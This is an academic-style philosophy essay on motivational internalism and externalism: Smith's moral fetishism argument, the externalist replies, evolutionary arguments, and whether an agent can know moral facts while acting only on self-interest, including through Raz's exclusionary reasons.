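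Gunnar Björnsson had earlier defended a similar approach. He argued that depressed people, VM patients and sadists are weak evidence against internalism if we treat it as part of a broad empirical theory of moral judgement, since such a theory can explain why the usual link between judgement and motivation sometimes fails. This is a reasonable way to treat exceptions, but as Björklund and colleagues note, an internalism that leaves amoralists conceivable cannot rule out a theory of moral judgement in advance. Even if Prinz is right about how humans make moral judgements, we can coherently suppose that another kind of agent could know what was wrong and feel nothing about it.

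## How externalists explain why moral judgements usually motivate

Unlike Patrick, most people usually feel some inclination to do what they judge they ought to do. Externalists have to explain this without saying that the judgement guarantees the inclination, and they also have to explain why the inclination tends to change when the judgement does. Suppose Mara has promised to help a friend move house, and on the way she comes across a stranger in need. At first she thinks she ought to keep her promise, and she is inclined to walk on. If she then decides that the stranger's need matters more, we would expect that inclination to fade and her to become inclined to help the stranger instead.

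Many desires could explain why someone does right on a single occasion. Mara may want her neighbours' approval, or she may like the person she is helping. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such desires may not explain why motivation follows judgement so reliably. If Mara privately changed her mind about what was right, her wish for approval would normally still motivate her to do the same thing as before.

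The pattern has exceptions. David Copp doubts that moral motivation is as regular as philosophers commonly suppose, and Zangwill's mercenary is one reason to share his doubt. Michael Smith avoids most of the exceptions by limiting his claim to good and strong-willed people. He says their motivation reliably changes when their moral judgements do.

### Two ways of wanting to do right

Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, borrows an example from W. V. O. Quine to explain a distinction that Smith's argument depends on. A woman who says "I want a sloop" may mean that any sloop would do, in which case her desire is *de dicto* and its content includes the concept of a sloop. Or she may want one particular boat in the harbour, which happens to be a sloop. That desire is *de re*, and she could have it without knowing what a sloop is.

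Mara has de dicto moral motivation if she wants to do what is right under that description, and returns the wallet because she has concluded that returning it is right. She has de re moral motivation if she wants the particular things that are in fact right, such as the owner getting the money back, whether or not she thinks of them as right. People who change their moral opinions must be mistaken either before or after the change, so philosophers discussing Smith's argument often use "de re" more loosely, for wanting the particular things that a person judges right.

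### The fetishism argument

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith imagines a supporter of a libertarian party who loses an argument with a friend before an election. The friend does more than persuade him that the social democrats would promote his values better. He persuades him that those values were fundamentally mistaken. The voter now judges that he ought to vote for the social democrats, and if he is good and strong-willed, he will want to. Smith argues that externalists cannot explain this change without misdescribing good people:

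1. When a good and strong-willed person's moral judgement changes, her motivation reliably changes to match.
2. If externalism is true, the new judgement does not guarantee the new motivation, so something else about good people must explain it.
3. Their existing de re desires cannot explain it. A desire to promote libertarian values would not make the voter want to support the social democrats.
4. The only remaining explanation is a de dicto desire to do whatever is right, from which good people derive their desires to do particular right acts.
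5. But good people care non-derivatively about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their friends and children.
6. Externalism therefore gives a false account of good people.

Smith supports the fifth step with an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger. If he wants to save his wife only because he wants to do right and has concluded that saving her is right, he has "one thought too many". Smith calls this kind of motivation "a fetish or moral vice". An internalist can say instead that the voter's new judgement gives him a desire to vote for the social democrats that does not depend on a general desire to do right. On Smith's analysis of rightness, the judgement will do this as long as the voter is rational.

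### Explaining the change without a general desire to do right

Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, thinks that existing de re desires can explain most changes of motivation. His example is a woman who judges that it is right not to give money to beggars because she thinks they would spend it on drugs. She learns that they would not, judges that she ought to give, and now wants to. If she wanted to help people in need all along, that desire does not have to change, because she has only learned that giving money would satisfy it.

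Smith's voter is harder to explain, because he changes his mind about which features make acts right, not just about which acts have them. Strandberg replies that someone like this may already have a desire that fits the new values. Suppose the woman used to think giving was right only if it encouraged people to look after themselves, and she now thinks it is right if it helps people in need. If she already had some desire to help people in need, that desire can explain why she now wants to give. Strandberg accepts that some people who change their minds have no such desire, and that externalists may need a de dicto desire to explain their motivation.

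Strandberg does not regard this as a concession to Smith. In his terms, a "substantially good" person reliably recognises which features make acts right, so she never has to change her mind about them. People who do change their minds are trying to do what they judge right, and he sees no reason to deny that a de dicto desire moves them. But this sets the standard of goodness very high. Many decent people come to think that animal suffering matters in itself after years of assuming it didn't, and Smith's argument is about people like them.

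Other externalists deny that a de dicto desire is the only alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copp suggests that a good person may simply be disposed to form an immediate desire to do whatever she comes to believe is right. When Mara concludes that she ought to return the wallet, she starts wanting to return it, without deriving this desire from any other. The proposal is still externalist, because someone could lack the disposition without being irrational.

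James Dreier proposes that a good person has a second-order desire. She wants to have a direct desire to do whatever she judges right. *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* reports that he starts from the idea of a maieutic end, one that people achieve by acquiring other ends. Someone who wants a hobby, for example, gets what she wants only when she begins to care about birds or model trains for their own sake. Similarly, Mara could satisfy her second-order desire only by coming to care directly about things like the owner getting the money back.

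Tenenbaum, in *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge*, objects that wanting to have a desire does not produce it. He cites Harry Frankfurt's example of a psychiatrist who wants to crave drugs so that he will know how addicts feel, but who may never feel the craving, however rational he is. Dreier could add a mechanism that turns the wish for a desire into the desire, but Tenenbaum points out that Dreier might as well posit a mechanism that leads straight from moral belief to desire, much as Copp does.

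*Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* raises the opposite objection, that the model makes the link between judgement and motivation too strong for an externalist. It argues that rationality requires the second-order desire because it makes a person's desires more coherent. Every rational person would then have some motivation to do what she judges right, and Dreier's model would be a form of internalism. But a selfish person's desires might already be coherent, and a wish to care about other people could make them less so.

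### A desire to do right alongside other concerns

Svavarsdóttir accepts something close to the desire that Smith describes, but denies that it alienates people from what they ought to care about. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, good people have a desire to be moral, which includes a concern for what is honest, fair, kind and considerate. This desire helps them move from judging that they ought to do something to wanting to do it. They need not think "this is the right thing to do" as they act, and they can care about other things too. The desires it produces may become independent of it. If Mara starts visiting a lonely neighbour because she thinks she ought to, she may end up going because she wants to know how he is.

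Smith later argued, in a passage Tenenbaum quotes, that people whose moral motivation depended entirely on a desire to do right would "positively eschew" direct concern for their family and friends. If Mara came to care about her neighbour for his own sake, she might keep visiting him even after deciding that she ought to spend the time with somebody else. Her desire to do right would no longer control her motivation, so a person who relied on that desire would have a reason to avoid such attachments.

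Tenenbaum replies that Smith cannot object to good people having a de dicto desire to do what is right, because Smith's own theory implies that they have one. Good people believe that it is right to do what is right, so by Smith's practicality requirement they are motivated to do what is right if they are rational. Smith's objection must therefore be that externalists derive good people's other moral desires from this one.

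It is hard to define "derive" so that the complaint applies only to externalists. If a desire is derivative whenever it depends on another mental state, then a desire that depends on a moral belief is derivative too, and the complaint also applies to Smith's own account. If a desire is derivative only when it aims at a cause of something else, the complaint does not apply to externalists, because helping the poor is an instance of doing right, not a cause of it.

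A definition that covered instances as well as causes would condemn harmless motives. Suppose a father takes his daughter to the park because he wants to spend more time with her. She could fairly be disappointed if the walk was part of a plan to become a better parent and he spent it envying his colleagues at a budget meeting, but not if he simply enjoyed her company. In both cases he wants to go to the park because going is a way of spending time with her, so the definition would condemn both.

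Tenenbaum then describes a good person who has both direct concerns and a desire to do right. Mary cares about honesty and about her friend Larry's feelings. She used to think she should always tell the truth, and she was ready to tell Larry that his poetry was juvenile. After talking to her friends, she concludes that she ought to spare his feelings, and she tells him that his poetry is deep and inspiring. She cared directly about both honesty and Larry all along, but her desire to do right first added weight to honesty and later to kindness. This also answers Smith's later argument, because Mary does not have to rid herself of a direct concern in case she changes her mind. If she does change her mind, her desire to do right can tip the balance against that concern.

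The account does not explain how someone acquires an entirely new concern. If Jane becomes convinced that she ought to be loyal to her country, she may at first be loyal only because she wants to do what is right. Tenenbaum doubts that we ordinarily expect more of a virtuous person, and he seems correct. It would be stranger if Jane accepted an argument for patriotism and immediately loved her country.

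### Cases where people need to care about what is right

Lillehammer denies that acting on a de dicto desire is a vice. He describes a woman who has grown tired of her husband and meets somebody charming at a party. She is indifferent to her husband's feelings for the moment, but she judges that an affair would be wrong, and her desire to do right stops her from having one. In another example, a man discovers that his son is a murderer. He goes to the police because he judges that he ought to, though he knows that the state will then execute his son. We would hardly think better of him if he directly desired to send his son to the gas chamber.

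These cases suggest that a desire to do right is useful when people's other motives fail. Aboodi (2016), in *One Thought Too Few*, makes the stronger claim that the best response to some situations requires this desire. In Aboodi's example, Simona is a leader who must make an important decision next week. The right choice depends on whether equality is valuable in itself, and she is no longer sure that it is. Her only good opportunity to think about the question is tomorrow afternoon, and she must set the time aside now. She is more curious about whether states can have property rights on the moon, but the answer to that question won't affect anything she has to do soon.

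Simona ought to spend the afternoon thinking about equality, but curiosity would lead her to think about the moon instead. Her concern for equality does not give her a motive for an open-minded inquiry that might lead her to give up that concern, but wanting to make the right choice, whatever it turns out to be, obviously would. The same is true of Smith's voter, who would have been irresponsible to change his fundamental values before an election without trying to find out which values were correct.

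Smith could say that Simona only wants to do whatever best fits all her values, and that this is not a fetish. Aboodi replies that externalists could then use the same motive to explain why people's motivation follows their judgements. Smith could also accept that a desire to do right is admirable while people are making up their minds, but not when they are acting. Aboodi thinks this would be hard to defend, because if the voter was right to examine his values out of a desire to do right, it is not clear why voting from the same desire should be less virtuous.

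Zhang (2021) nevertheless defends a strict version of Smith's charge, on which people are moral fetishists even if a de dicto desire is only part of what motivates them. That version would make Simona a fetishist for taking care over her decision, which is hard to believe.

### Sympathy, justification and upbringing

Externalists also need to explain why so many people want to be moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Brink suggests that the explanation may lie in human nature. If Hume was right that sympathy is a deep and widely shared human trait, most people will have some desire to do what they think morality requires. Moral motivation would then be widespread and predictable, even though a person could lack sympathy. But sympathy explains why people care about others better than it explains why their motivation changes whenever their judgement does. The murderer's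 father presumably feels no less sympathy for his son once he decides to report him.

Peter Railton appeals to people's wish to be able to justify their conduct from a more impartial standpoint. This wish would follow changes of judgement more closely. If Mara no longer thinks she could justify keeping the wallet to a neutral observer, the wish gives her a motive to return it. The wish is almost as general as a desire to do right, so Smith could object to it on the same grounds. Externalists could again reply that people have direct concerns too. Railton also relies on more ordinary motives. He says that if we want people to take morality seriously, we should ask how to change the way we live so that moral conduct more often serves the ends they already have. A town that rewarded people for handing in lost wallets would be an example.

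Lillehammer adds that people can acquire direct moral concerns through experience, education and reflection. Someone with a mercenary attitude to human life may start to care about suffering after seeing the horrors of war, and a child may come to love her country because her school taught her its values. Upbringing might also teach people to act on their own moral conclusions, which would give them the disposition Copp describes. Upbringing could then explain why moral judgements usually motivate people and why they motivate some people much less than others.

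Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, notes that some externalists think people often want to do something first and judge it worth doing afterwards. This would explain why judgements and motives usually agree, but not how a new judgement can change what someone wants.

### An evolutionary argument against most externalists

Suikkanen argues that evolution counts against most externalist explanations. His argument concerns normative concepts in general, such as "ought" and "reason", not specifically moral ones. He assumes that these concepts helped our ancestors to plan and co-operate. Suppose a group hunted by finding animals, chasing them to a particular place and releasing traps, and everyone wanted the easy job of releasing the traps. Agreeing about who ought to do what would help the hunters only if it affected what they were motivated to do.

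Natural selection could have linked moral judgement to motivation directly, so that a judgement motivates anyone with a general tendency to make her beliefs and desires coherent. Or it could have linked them indirectly, so that a judgement motivates people only with the help of something further, such as a de dicto desire, a second-order desire or Copp's disposition. Suikkanen compares these options to two ways marine bacteria could avoid oxygen. A bacterium could detect the oxygen itself or, as some do, use the earth's magnetic field to find deeper water, which usually contains less oxygen. The indirect method is less reliable where deep water does contain oxygen.

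Suikkanen also expects an indirect link between judgement and motivation to be less reliable than a direct one. It would work well only if nearly everyone had the additional desire or disposition strongly throughout their lives, and even the desires for food and sex are not that constant. People might also fail to connect the desire with their judgement, just as a woman with a declining business may know that most such businesses fail without concluding that hers will. He allows that people may have evolved both kinds of link, because natural selection often favours having a second mechanism in case one fails.

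Even if Suikkanen is right about planning, moral judgements may work differently. He objects that an indirect link would leave many people only weakly motivated to follow their judgements. That would be a serious problem for a group of hunters, but Zangwill finds similar variation in how much people care about morality. The direct link might therefore hold only for overall verdicts about what to do. Suikkanen's direct link also holds only for people who tend towards coherence, so it would support a conditional internalism, not the simple version.

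### Whether internalists escape the charge

Smith's argument favours internalism only if internalists can explain changes in motivation without making good people fetishists too. Teemu Toppinen defends the argument in *Moral Fetishism Revisited* (2004), but he also considers the worry that its success would undermine internalist theories as well. On Smith's theory, the voter's new desire comes from a belief about what he would want if he were fully rational. A critic could object that the voter should care about his fellow citizens, not about what his ideal self would want. Smith can answer that the belief causes a direct desire without giving the voter a further aim from which to derive it. But Copp can say the same about the belief that voting for the social democrats is right.

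Lillehammer suggests that Smith's view involves a different kind of fetishism, that of being moved by one's moral judgements no matter what they are. On Smith's view, someone who came to believe that morality required drowning disabled babies would be irrational if she had no inclination to do it. Smith's requirement is wide-scope, so she could satisfy it by giving up the judgement instead of acquiring the motivation. Even so, the example makes it doubtful that being reliably motivated by one's moral judgements is always a virtue.

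Externalists can also accept Smith's claim about good and strong-willed people. Lillehammer suggests that perhaps we call people good and strong-willed only if their moral judgements reliably motivate them. If so, Smith's claim follows from what we mean by a good and strong-willed person, and it does not show that someone who is rational but not good must be motivated too. Bosco (2025) also questions whether the charge of fetishism is as decisive against externalism as Smith thinks. The charge is a good objection to externalists who say that good people care about nothing for its own sake except doing right. Copp, Dreier and Svavarsdóttir do not say this, though they must accept that someone who lacked the relevant desire or disposition could make the same judgements and not care.

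## What internalism requires of an agent who must ignore moral properties

Suppose that Mara must have no motives except those that her own interests give her. If externalists are right, she can judge that she ought to return the wallet and still meet this requirement, so long as she lacks the further desire that makes most people care about morality. If simple internalism is true, she cannot:

1. Necessarily, anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it.
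2. Mara has no motivation except what her own interests give her.
3. Her own interests give her no motivation to return the wallet.
4. So she has no motivation to return the wallet (from 2 and 3).
5. So she does not judge that she morally ought to return it (from 1 and 4).

Step 3 is true because nobody saw her and there is no reward. To cover cases with a reward, such as Sneddon's, the argument needs the stronger premise that the judgement itself supplies some motivation.

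Mara could fail to make the judgement because she is ignorant, undecided or incapable. She is ignorant if the question has never occurred to her or she has answered it wrongly, and undecided if she has considered it without reaching a conclusion. She is incapable if, like a very young child, she cannot make moral judgements at all. An error theorist who thinks that nothing is ever wrong also meets the requirement. If moral realists are correct, this theorist is ignorant of moral facts despite having thought hard about them.

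The argument allows Mara to know some moral facts. Simple internalism covers only judgements that she ought to do something, so she can know that an act is merely permissible. If the wallet were a present, she could know that she was free to keep it. But some moral mistakes would not free her from moral motivation. If she wrongly thought she was obliged to keep the money for her family's sake, that judgement could give her a moral motive to do what was already prudent.

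### When a moral motive changes what she does

If Mara's actions only have to follow prudence, she can often judge that she ought to return the wallet and still meet that requirement. Suppose her interests motivate her to keep it with a strength of 5, and her moral judgement motivates her to return it with a strength of 1. She keeps it, so prudence governs her action even though it does not supply all her motivation.

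The outcome changes when she also has prudential motives to return the wallet, such as fear of discovery. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that the strengths of motives can be added together.

| Prudential pull towards keeping | Prudential pull towards returning | Moral pull towards returning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | She keeps it |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1 | She returns it, although prudence favours keeping it |
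| 5 | 5 | 1 | She returns it |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Nothing in her motives settles the matter |

The moral pull makes a difference whenever it is larger than the gap between the prudential pulls, but a simple internalist need not think it is large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophical accounts of moral motivation generally don't specify its strength, and it might be extremely weak. If it were 0.001, Mara would act as a purely prudent person would unless her interests were almost perfectly balanced.

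Mara's interests are balanced whenever a choice matters to other people but not to her. Suppose the wallet contains no cash, only the owner's photographs of his late wife, and Mara is standing between a litter bin and his letterbox. Neither option affects her interests. If she judges that she ought to put the photographs through the letterbox, even the slightest moral motivation will decide what she does.

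Hume used a case like this to argue that people are not wholly selfish. He imagined someone with no concern for others having to choose between the prosperity and the ruin of nations. This person would have no inclination towards either, like a donkey between two pieces of wood. Hume thought an ordinary person with nothing to lose would choose prosperity, however selfish he was.

Eggers (2015), in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, adapts the example to moral judgement. A man called M thinks lying is wrong. He can press one of two buttons to decide whether the inhabitants of a distant planet will be honest or will often lie to one another. He will never live there, nobody will find out what he did, and he feels no compassion for other people. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, so laziness is unlikely to outweigh a weak moral motive. If his judgement motivates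 him at all, he should choose honesty.

Eggers gave about 120 German students one of four versions of the story. In the basic version, more than 80 per cent predicted that M would choose honesty, and fewer than 13 per cent thought he would be unable to decide. Only 59 per cent predicted honesty when M was considering morality for the first time. But over 83 per cent did so in a version where M had never been interested in morality before and also concluded that the other button would make things morally worse.

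Eggers takes the results to support simple internalism as an account of most people's concept of moral judgement. The groups were small, though, and the students predicted what M would do, not whether he could have done anything else. They may have assumed that he was disposed, as most people are, to act on his moral conclusions. Copp could accept that explanation and remain an externalist.

Mara might toss a coin to keep morality from deciding a tie. But if she has some motivation to return the photographs, she presumably also has some motivation to return them rather than take an even chance of throwing them away. She would need a prudential reason for tossing the coin that outweighed this motivation, such as a dislike of dithering.

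Ties also matter for checking whether Mara has moral motives. Eggers points out that conduct reveals only the motives that were strong enough to produce it. If Mara keeps the 400, an observer cannot tell whether a moral pull of 1 was outweighed by a prudential pull of 5 or there was no moral pull at all. The observer would learn more from watching her with the photographs.

### What she can know without making the judgement

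Simple internalism applies only when Mara has made up her mind about what she herself ought to do. Faraci and McPherson contrast judging with wondering. Someone may wonder whether she should be a vegetarian before judging that she should, and there is no reason to expect the wondering alone to motivate her. Mara could therefore wonder whether she ought to return the wallet without feeling any pull to return it. But some moral questions are so easy that it is hard to ask them and remain undecided.

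#### Judgements about other people

Mara might instead judge only what other people do. Suppose her colleague Tom finds a wallet and she judges that he ought to return it. Simple internalism, as defined here, does not imply that this judgement motivates her. But Eggers widens the thesis so that anyone who judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it, to keep others from doing it, or both. Mara might then feel inclined to urge Tom to hand the wallet in, even if he would resent it.

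Her position is awkward even without the wider thesis. If her situation is like Tom's in every relevant way, whatever shows that he ought to return his wallet also shows that she ought to return hers. She can avoid that conclusion only by failing to compare the two cases or by believing that they differ. She would be less likely to draw conclusions about her own obligations if she judged people whose circumstances are nothing like hers, such as generals or surgeons.

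#### Right-making features

Mara can also know the facts that make keeping the wallet wrong, such as that the money belongs to someone else and that he will be short of it, without concluding that keeping it is wrong. Simple internalism links motivation to that verdict, not to the facts themselves. But most people who have moral concepts and know such facts reach the verdict without trying, so Mara would have to lack those concepts or stop herself from drawing the conclusion. Even if she avoided the verdict, the owner's distress might move her through pity, a motive that is neither prudential nor the result of a moral judgement.

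Concepts such as fairness and cruelty seem both to describe an act and to evaluate it. *Minds and Morals* (Sawyer 2014) discusses Mark Greenberg's example of Alice, a libertarian philosopher who comes to believe that fairness is nothing more than equality and that equality has no value. She still classifies procedures as fair or unfair as accurately as before, but their fairness no longer motivates her.

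Sawyer explains this by saying that we can think with concepts we only partly understand. For example, someone can have beliefs about penguins while knowing little about what they eat or where they live. In Sawyer's view, only a complete grasp of a moral concept guarantees motivation. Mara could therefore judge that keeping the wallet was unfair and feel no motivation to act on that judgement, but her understanding of fairness would be incomplete.

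An externalist could reply that Alice understands fairness but is wrong about its importance. On either interpretation, she is not a counterexample to simple internalism about judgements of what one morally ought to do, because she no longer thinks that she ought to be fair. Mara could also classify acts as fair or unfair, provided she never concluded from an act's unfairness that she ought to avoid it.

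#### Reports of what others think

Mara may find it useful to know which acts her neighbours call wrong, since people who do them lose friends. She can track this by using "wrong" in inverted commas. In two of Eggers's versions, M starts from a similar position. He has noticed that some people consider lying a moral issue, but he has never been interested in such matters. A simple internalist need not expect him to have any moral motivation until he decides for himself that lying is wrong.

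But other people's opinions can be evidence. If Mara thinks her neighbours are good judges of right and wrong, their disapproval gives her a reason to believe that keeping the wallet is wrong. To report their opinions without forming a moral judgement of her own, she must either avoid asking how reliable they are or believe they are not reliable enough to settle the question.

### Why a low credence may not be enough

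Mara might allow herself a low credence, or degree of confidence, that she ought to return the wallet, say 20 per cent. This falls well short of judging that she ought to return it, so simple internalism alone does not imply that she has any motivation to return it.

But if motivation were proportional to confidence, as in the theory that Zangwill attacks, even a low credence would give her a small moral motive. If certainty would produce a motive of strength 1, a credence of 20 per cent would produce one of 0.2, which is enough to break a tie. Only a credence of zero would leave her with purely prudential motives, and few people who understand the question could be that sure they had no obligation.

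A simple internalist can reject proportionality and say that motivation begins only when confidence is high enough to count as judgement. But it would be strange if Mara had no motivation as the evidence accumulated and then gained some when one small piece of evidence raised her confidence past the threshold. Non-cognitivists may find this view especially hard to accept. If a moral judgement is a desire-like state, a tentative moral opinion is naturally understood as a weaker state of the same kind, and even a weak desire motivates to some extent.

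Mara's uncertainty could also lead her to a different judgement that she is certain of. She may be sure that she ought not to take a one-in-five chance of wronging somebody just to clear a debt. She would then judge outright that she ought to return the wallet because of the risk, and simple internalism would apply to her after all.

### How the weaker versions change the argument

If the link between judgement and motivation holds only for psychologically normal people, Mara could know her obligation and be unmoved because she was severely depressed. But depression would be a poor way to make her prudent because, as Faraci and McPherson note, a depressed person may also struggle to do what he thinks would make him feel better. If the link holds only for morally perceptive people, Mara can reach the correct verdict without being moved by it, as long as she does not see the situation as a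 virtuous person would.

If internalism holds only for practically rational people, the argument shows that Mara either is irrational or does not make the judgement. Faraci and McPherson describe this irrationality as structural, meaning that her attitudes do not fit together, as when somebody believes both a claim and its negation. To be both rational and purely prudent, she must therefore avoid judging that she has obligations her interests give her no motive to fulfil.

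Deferred versions allow Mara to be rational, well informed and unmoved, provided that moral judgements once motivated her or that they motivate other people in her community. Faraci and McPherson point out that communal versions have a surprising implication, since two people could have identical brain states and dispositions while only one of them counts as making moral judgements, because the other belongs to an unsuitable community. On these versions, an exact double of Mara who grew up on the island where morality had never moved anyone would not make moral judgements, although she would sort acts just as Mara does. It is hard to see what relevant fact about the wallet she would fail to know.

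The conclusion is weakest if internalism is non-constitutional, because an unmoved Mara could then keep the same belief, though it would no longer count as a moral judgement. Faraci and McPherson compare moral judgements on this view to "Tuesday beliefs", meaning beliefs that somebody holds on a Tuesday. Every Tuesday belief necessarily occurs on a Tuesday, but a person can still hold the same belief on Wednesday. Similarly, Mara would not become ignorant by losing her motivation.

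The argument therefore needs a theory on which moral belief itself guarantees motivation if it is to show that Mara must be ignorant of moral facts. Non-cognitivism supports simple internalism, but it isn't such a theory. According to non-cognitivists, an unmoved Mara lacks a desire-like attitude, and lacking an attitude isn't obviously the same as missing a fact. The argument works best for someone who thinks, unlike Hume's followers, that moral beliefs always motivate by themselves.

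### Is an unmoved agent irrational?

Philosophers have often wanted to show that amoralists are irrational, so as to have something to say to them. DeBruin (2020), in *Can One Justify Morality To Fooles?*, describes the worry that an amoralist may deny there is any reason to be moral and leave us with no answer.

Zavaliy (2012) argues in *On Rational Amoralists* that calling amoral people such as psychopaths irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. A similar dilemma arises for Mara. If irrationality is choosing bad means to one's ends, she is not irrational, because keeping the money is an effective way to clear her debt. If it is failing to respond to moral considerations, calling her irrational only repeats that she does not care about morality.

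Faraci and McPherson mention research suggesting that psychopaths reason badly about practical matters. Rationalists could use this to explain why morality does not move psychopaths, but they would need to show that the poor reasoning causes the indifference. Even then, the explanation would not apply to someone who reasons well about her own long-term interests.

Zarpentine also uses research on psychopaths, but to challenge what Smith calls the rationalist's substantive claim, that reason in fact requires what morality requires. He distinguishes this from the claim that our concept of a moral requirement is the concept of a requirement of reason. If the substantive claim is false, reason does not require Mara to return the wallet. But if she judged that returning it was right and had no motivation to do so, she would still violate Smith's practicality requirement, and could be incoherent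 even though her conduct broke no rule of reason.

*Moral Requirements Are Still Not Rational Requirements* offers another description of what may be wrong with Mara. It distinguishes rationality from sagacity, a kind of practical wisdom, and argues that we cannot legitimately expect people to be sagacious. Moral requirements may still give someone reasons if she has the right perceptual capacity or her upbringing gave her suitable desires. If Mara has neither, her indifference may be a serious shortcoming without being irrational.

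In *Moral rationalism and rational amoralism* (2010), Mark van Roojen tries to reconcile two ideas that seem incompatible, moral rationalism and the possibility of rational amoralists. Björklund and colleagues nevertheless list him among philosophers who make practical rationality the condition for moral motivation. A rationalist could allow for rational amoralists by separating what Mara knows from how she thinks about it. If she drinks from a glass without knowing that it contains poison, she has done something harmful but not irrational. Similarly, wrongness might consist in a violation of reason even if Mara recognises wrong acts only by their harmful effects. She could then know that keeping the wallet was wrong without realising that it was contrary to reason, and be rational but unmoved.

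A rationalist who took this view would have to give up Smith's claim that every rational person who makes a moral judgement has some motivation to act on it. The claim would hold only for those who also understood what wrongness was. This would bring the view close to Sawyer's, since Mara would have moral knowledge without fully understanding what she knew.

Van Roojen's book *A Sensible Moral Rationalism* uses a broader idea of rationality. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *New book from van Roojen to be released in June* (2026), this idea combines structural and substantive components to make it plausible that moral requirements are requirements of rationality. If substantive rationality includes caring about the right things, Mara could be irrational even if her attitudes were perfectly coherent. But the charge of triviality then returns, because an opponent could accept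 that Mara falls short of this standard and still hold that she knows her obligation.

### Recognising what to ignore

Someone who has never acquired moral concepts can easily be ignorant of moral properties. This is harder for someone like Mara, who has moral concepts and must use them selectively. It seems that she must notice that keeping the wallet is wrong before she can ignore its wrongness. If simple internalism is true, she will already have some motivation to return the wallet once she notices this.

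The agent could avoid the problem by turning to something else whenever she begins to ask whether an act is right, before she reaches an answer. She would need only to recognise a moral question, not to know its answer, just as someone can skip the football results without knowing who won. But she would then miss the moral judgements that agree with prudence as well as those that conflict with it. To suppress only the conflicting ones, she would have to know, or at least suspect, which they were, and that suspicion might itself be a low credence that she was about to do wrong.

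Mara could instead avoid thinking about the features that usually make acts wrong, such as other people's poverty or distress. But she often needs this information to pursue her own interests. If poor owners search harder for lost wallets, she would underestimate her chance of being caught if she ignored an owner's poverty. A list of forbidden topics would also fail to cover unfamiliar kinds of wrongdoing.

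A friend who understood morality could do the sorting for Mara, describing each situation to her and leaving out anything likely to provoke a moral judgement. She would avoid making the judgement only because the friend had made it. The friend would also need some motive for helping. If simple internalism is true and extends to judgements about other people's conduct, his own moral judgements would give him some motivation to see that she acted rightly.

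Mara might also detect wrongness without judging that anything is wrong. An unconscious process could steer her attention away from morally troubling facts, much as people look away from a wound before thinking about it. Or she could learn to predict which acts other people condemn, as Hare suggests amoralists do, and use those predictions as a filter. Both suggestions are consistent with simple internalism, but in both, something about Mara still responds to the features that make acts wrong, so moral properties may influence what she thinks about even if they never give her a motive.

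Finally, she might make the judgement and then forget it. Simple internalism implies only that she has some motivation while she holds the judgement. If she concludes on Monday that she ought to return the wallet but has forgotten this by Friday, she can then act from purely prudential motives. But she did not meet the requirement on Monday, and unless she forgets the evidence too, she may reach the same conclusion again.

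### Exclusionary reasons

People often ignore considerations they are aware of. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained this with the idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. In the critical study *Requiem for a Concept*, Moore reports that Raz was still defending the idea unchanged in 2021.

Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, explains the idea using two levels of reasons. A first-order reason counts for or against doing something, and a second-order reason counts for or against acting on a first-order reason. For example, somebody's decision to go to the theatre on Monday evening gives her a reason not to act on her wish to watch a football match that night, even though she may still want to see the match and it may still be worth seeing.

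Excluding a reason is therefore different from outweighing it. When prudence pulls with a strength of 5 and moral judgement with a strength of 1, the moral consideration is outweighed. If Mara successfully followed a policy of excluding moral considerations, she would keep the wallet even if the moral pull were 9. In a tie, she would not let the moral pull decide and would have to settle it some other way.

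Some of Raz's critics think his theory also implies that people should not think about excluded reasons. On that interpretation, someone who has decided to spend her holidays in Santorini should avoid thinking about the beaches of Chalkidiki. If Mara followed a similar policy, she would face the problem of having to recognise thoughts in order to avoid them. Raz rejected this interpretation because he held that exclusionary reasons exclude only acting on a consideration. Mara could therefore think about the wrongness of keeping the wallet, provided that it did not determine what she did.

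Hatzistavrou distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of this restriction. On the strong reading, a smoker who has given up should no longer feel any pull towards cigarettes. On the weak reading, she may feel the pull as long as it does not lead her to smoke. He prefers the weak reading, because excluding a reason does not cancel it. He imagines a pilot whose superiors order her to bomb her village, where her children live. Even if the order is legitimate, she has a reason to disobey. If a rule required her to feel no inclination to spare the village, she would have to be like a depressed person whose beliefs about her reasons do not move her.

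If simple internalism is true, Mara cannot meet the demand of the strong reading while she judges that she ought to return the wallet, because she cannot make that judgement and lack any inclination to act on it. She can meet the demand of the weak reading, since she can know that keeping the wallet is wrong and feel some pull to return it without letting that pull determine her action.

Hatzistavrou shows that a motive can incline someone to act without being what gets them to act, even when nobody has to resist temptation. A gangster has two motives for killing a man, money and revenge. The money would have been enough, but he does it for revenge. A moral inclination could likewise be present in Mara without being what gets her to act.

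Moore objected that we cannot choose which of our motives will cause our actions, so nobody can comply with an exclusionary reason. Raz replied that we can control our motives through the reasoning by which we form beliefs. Hatzistavrou finds that reply inadequate, because desires and habits also affect what we do, and many of our desires do not come from reasoning. In his view, people can comply as long as the excluded motive does not have to cause their intention. People can sometimes resist a motive they continue to feel, as when some smokers give up or some frightened soldiers obey orders.

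Raz mostly used the idea to explain commitments and authority, and his theory of obligation makes it awkward to apply to morality as Mara needs to. As Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Raz held that some obligations are first-order reasons protected by an exclusionary reason. If Mara's obligation to return the wallet is of this kind, it already gives her a reason not to act on some of the considerations in favour of keeping it. An instruction to exclude the obligation instead would need a separate justification. Mara could adopt the policy without one, but she would only be acting as if she had an exclusionary reason.

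She would also need to know whether the policy was working. If she puts the photographs through the letterbox, she may believe she did it because the letterbox was slightly nearer than the bin. But people often misunderstand their own motives, and the reluctance to do wrong that she was trying to exclude could have determined her choice without her noticing.

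## What externalism permits: knowing moral facts while acting on prudence

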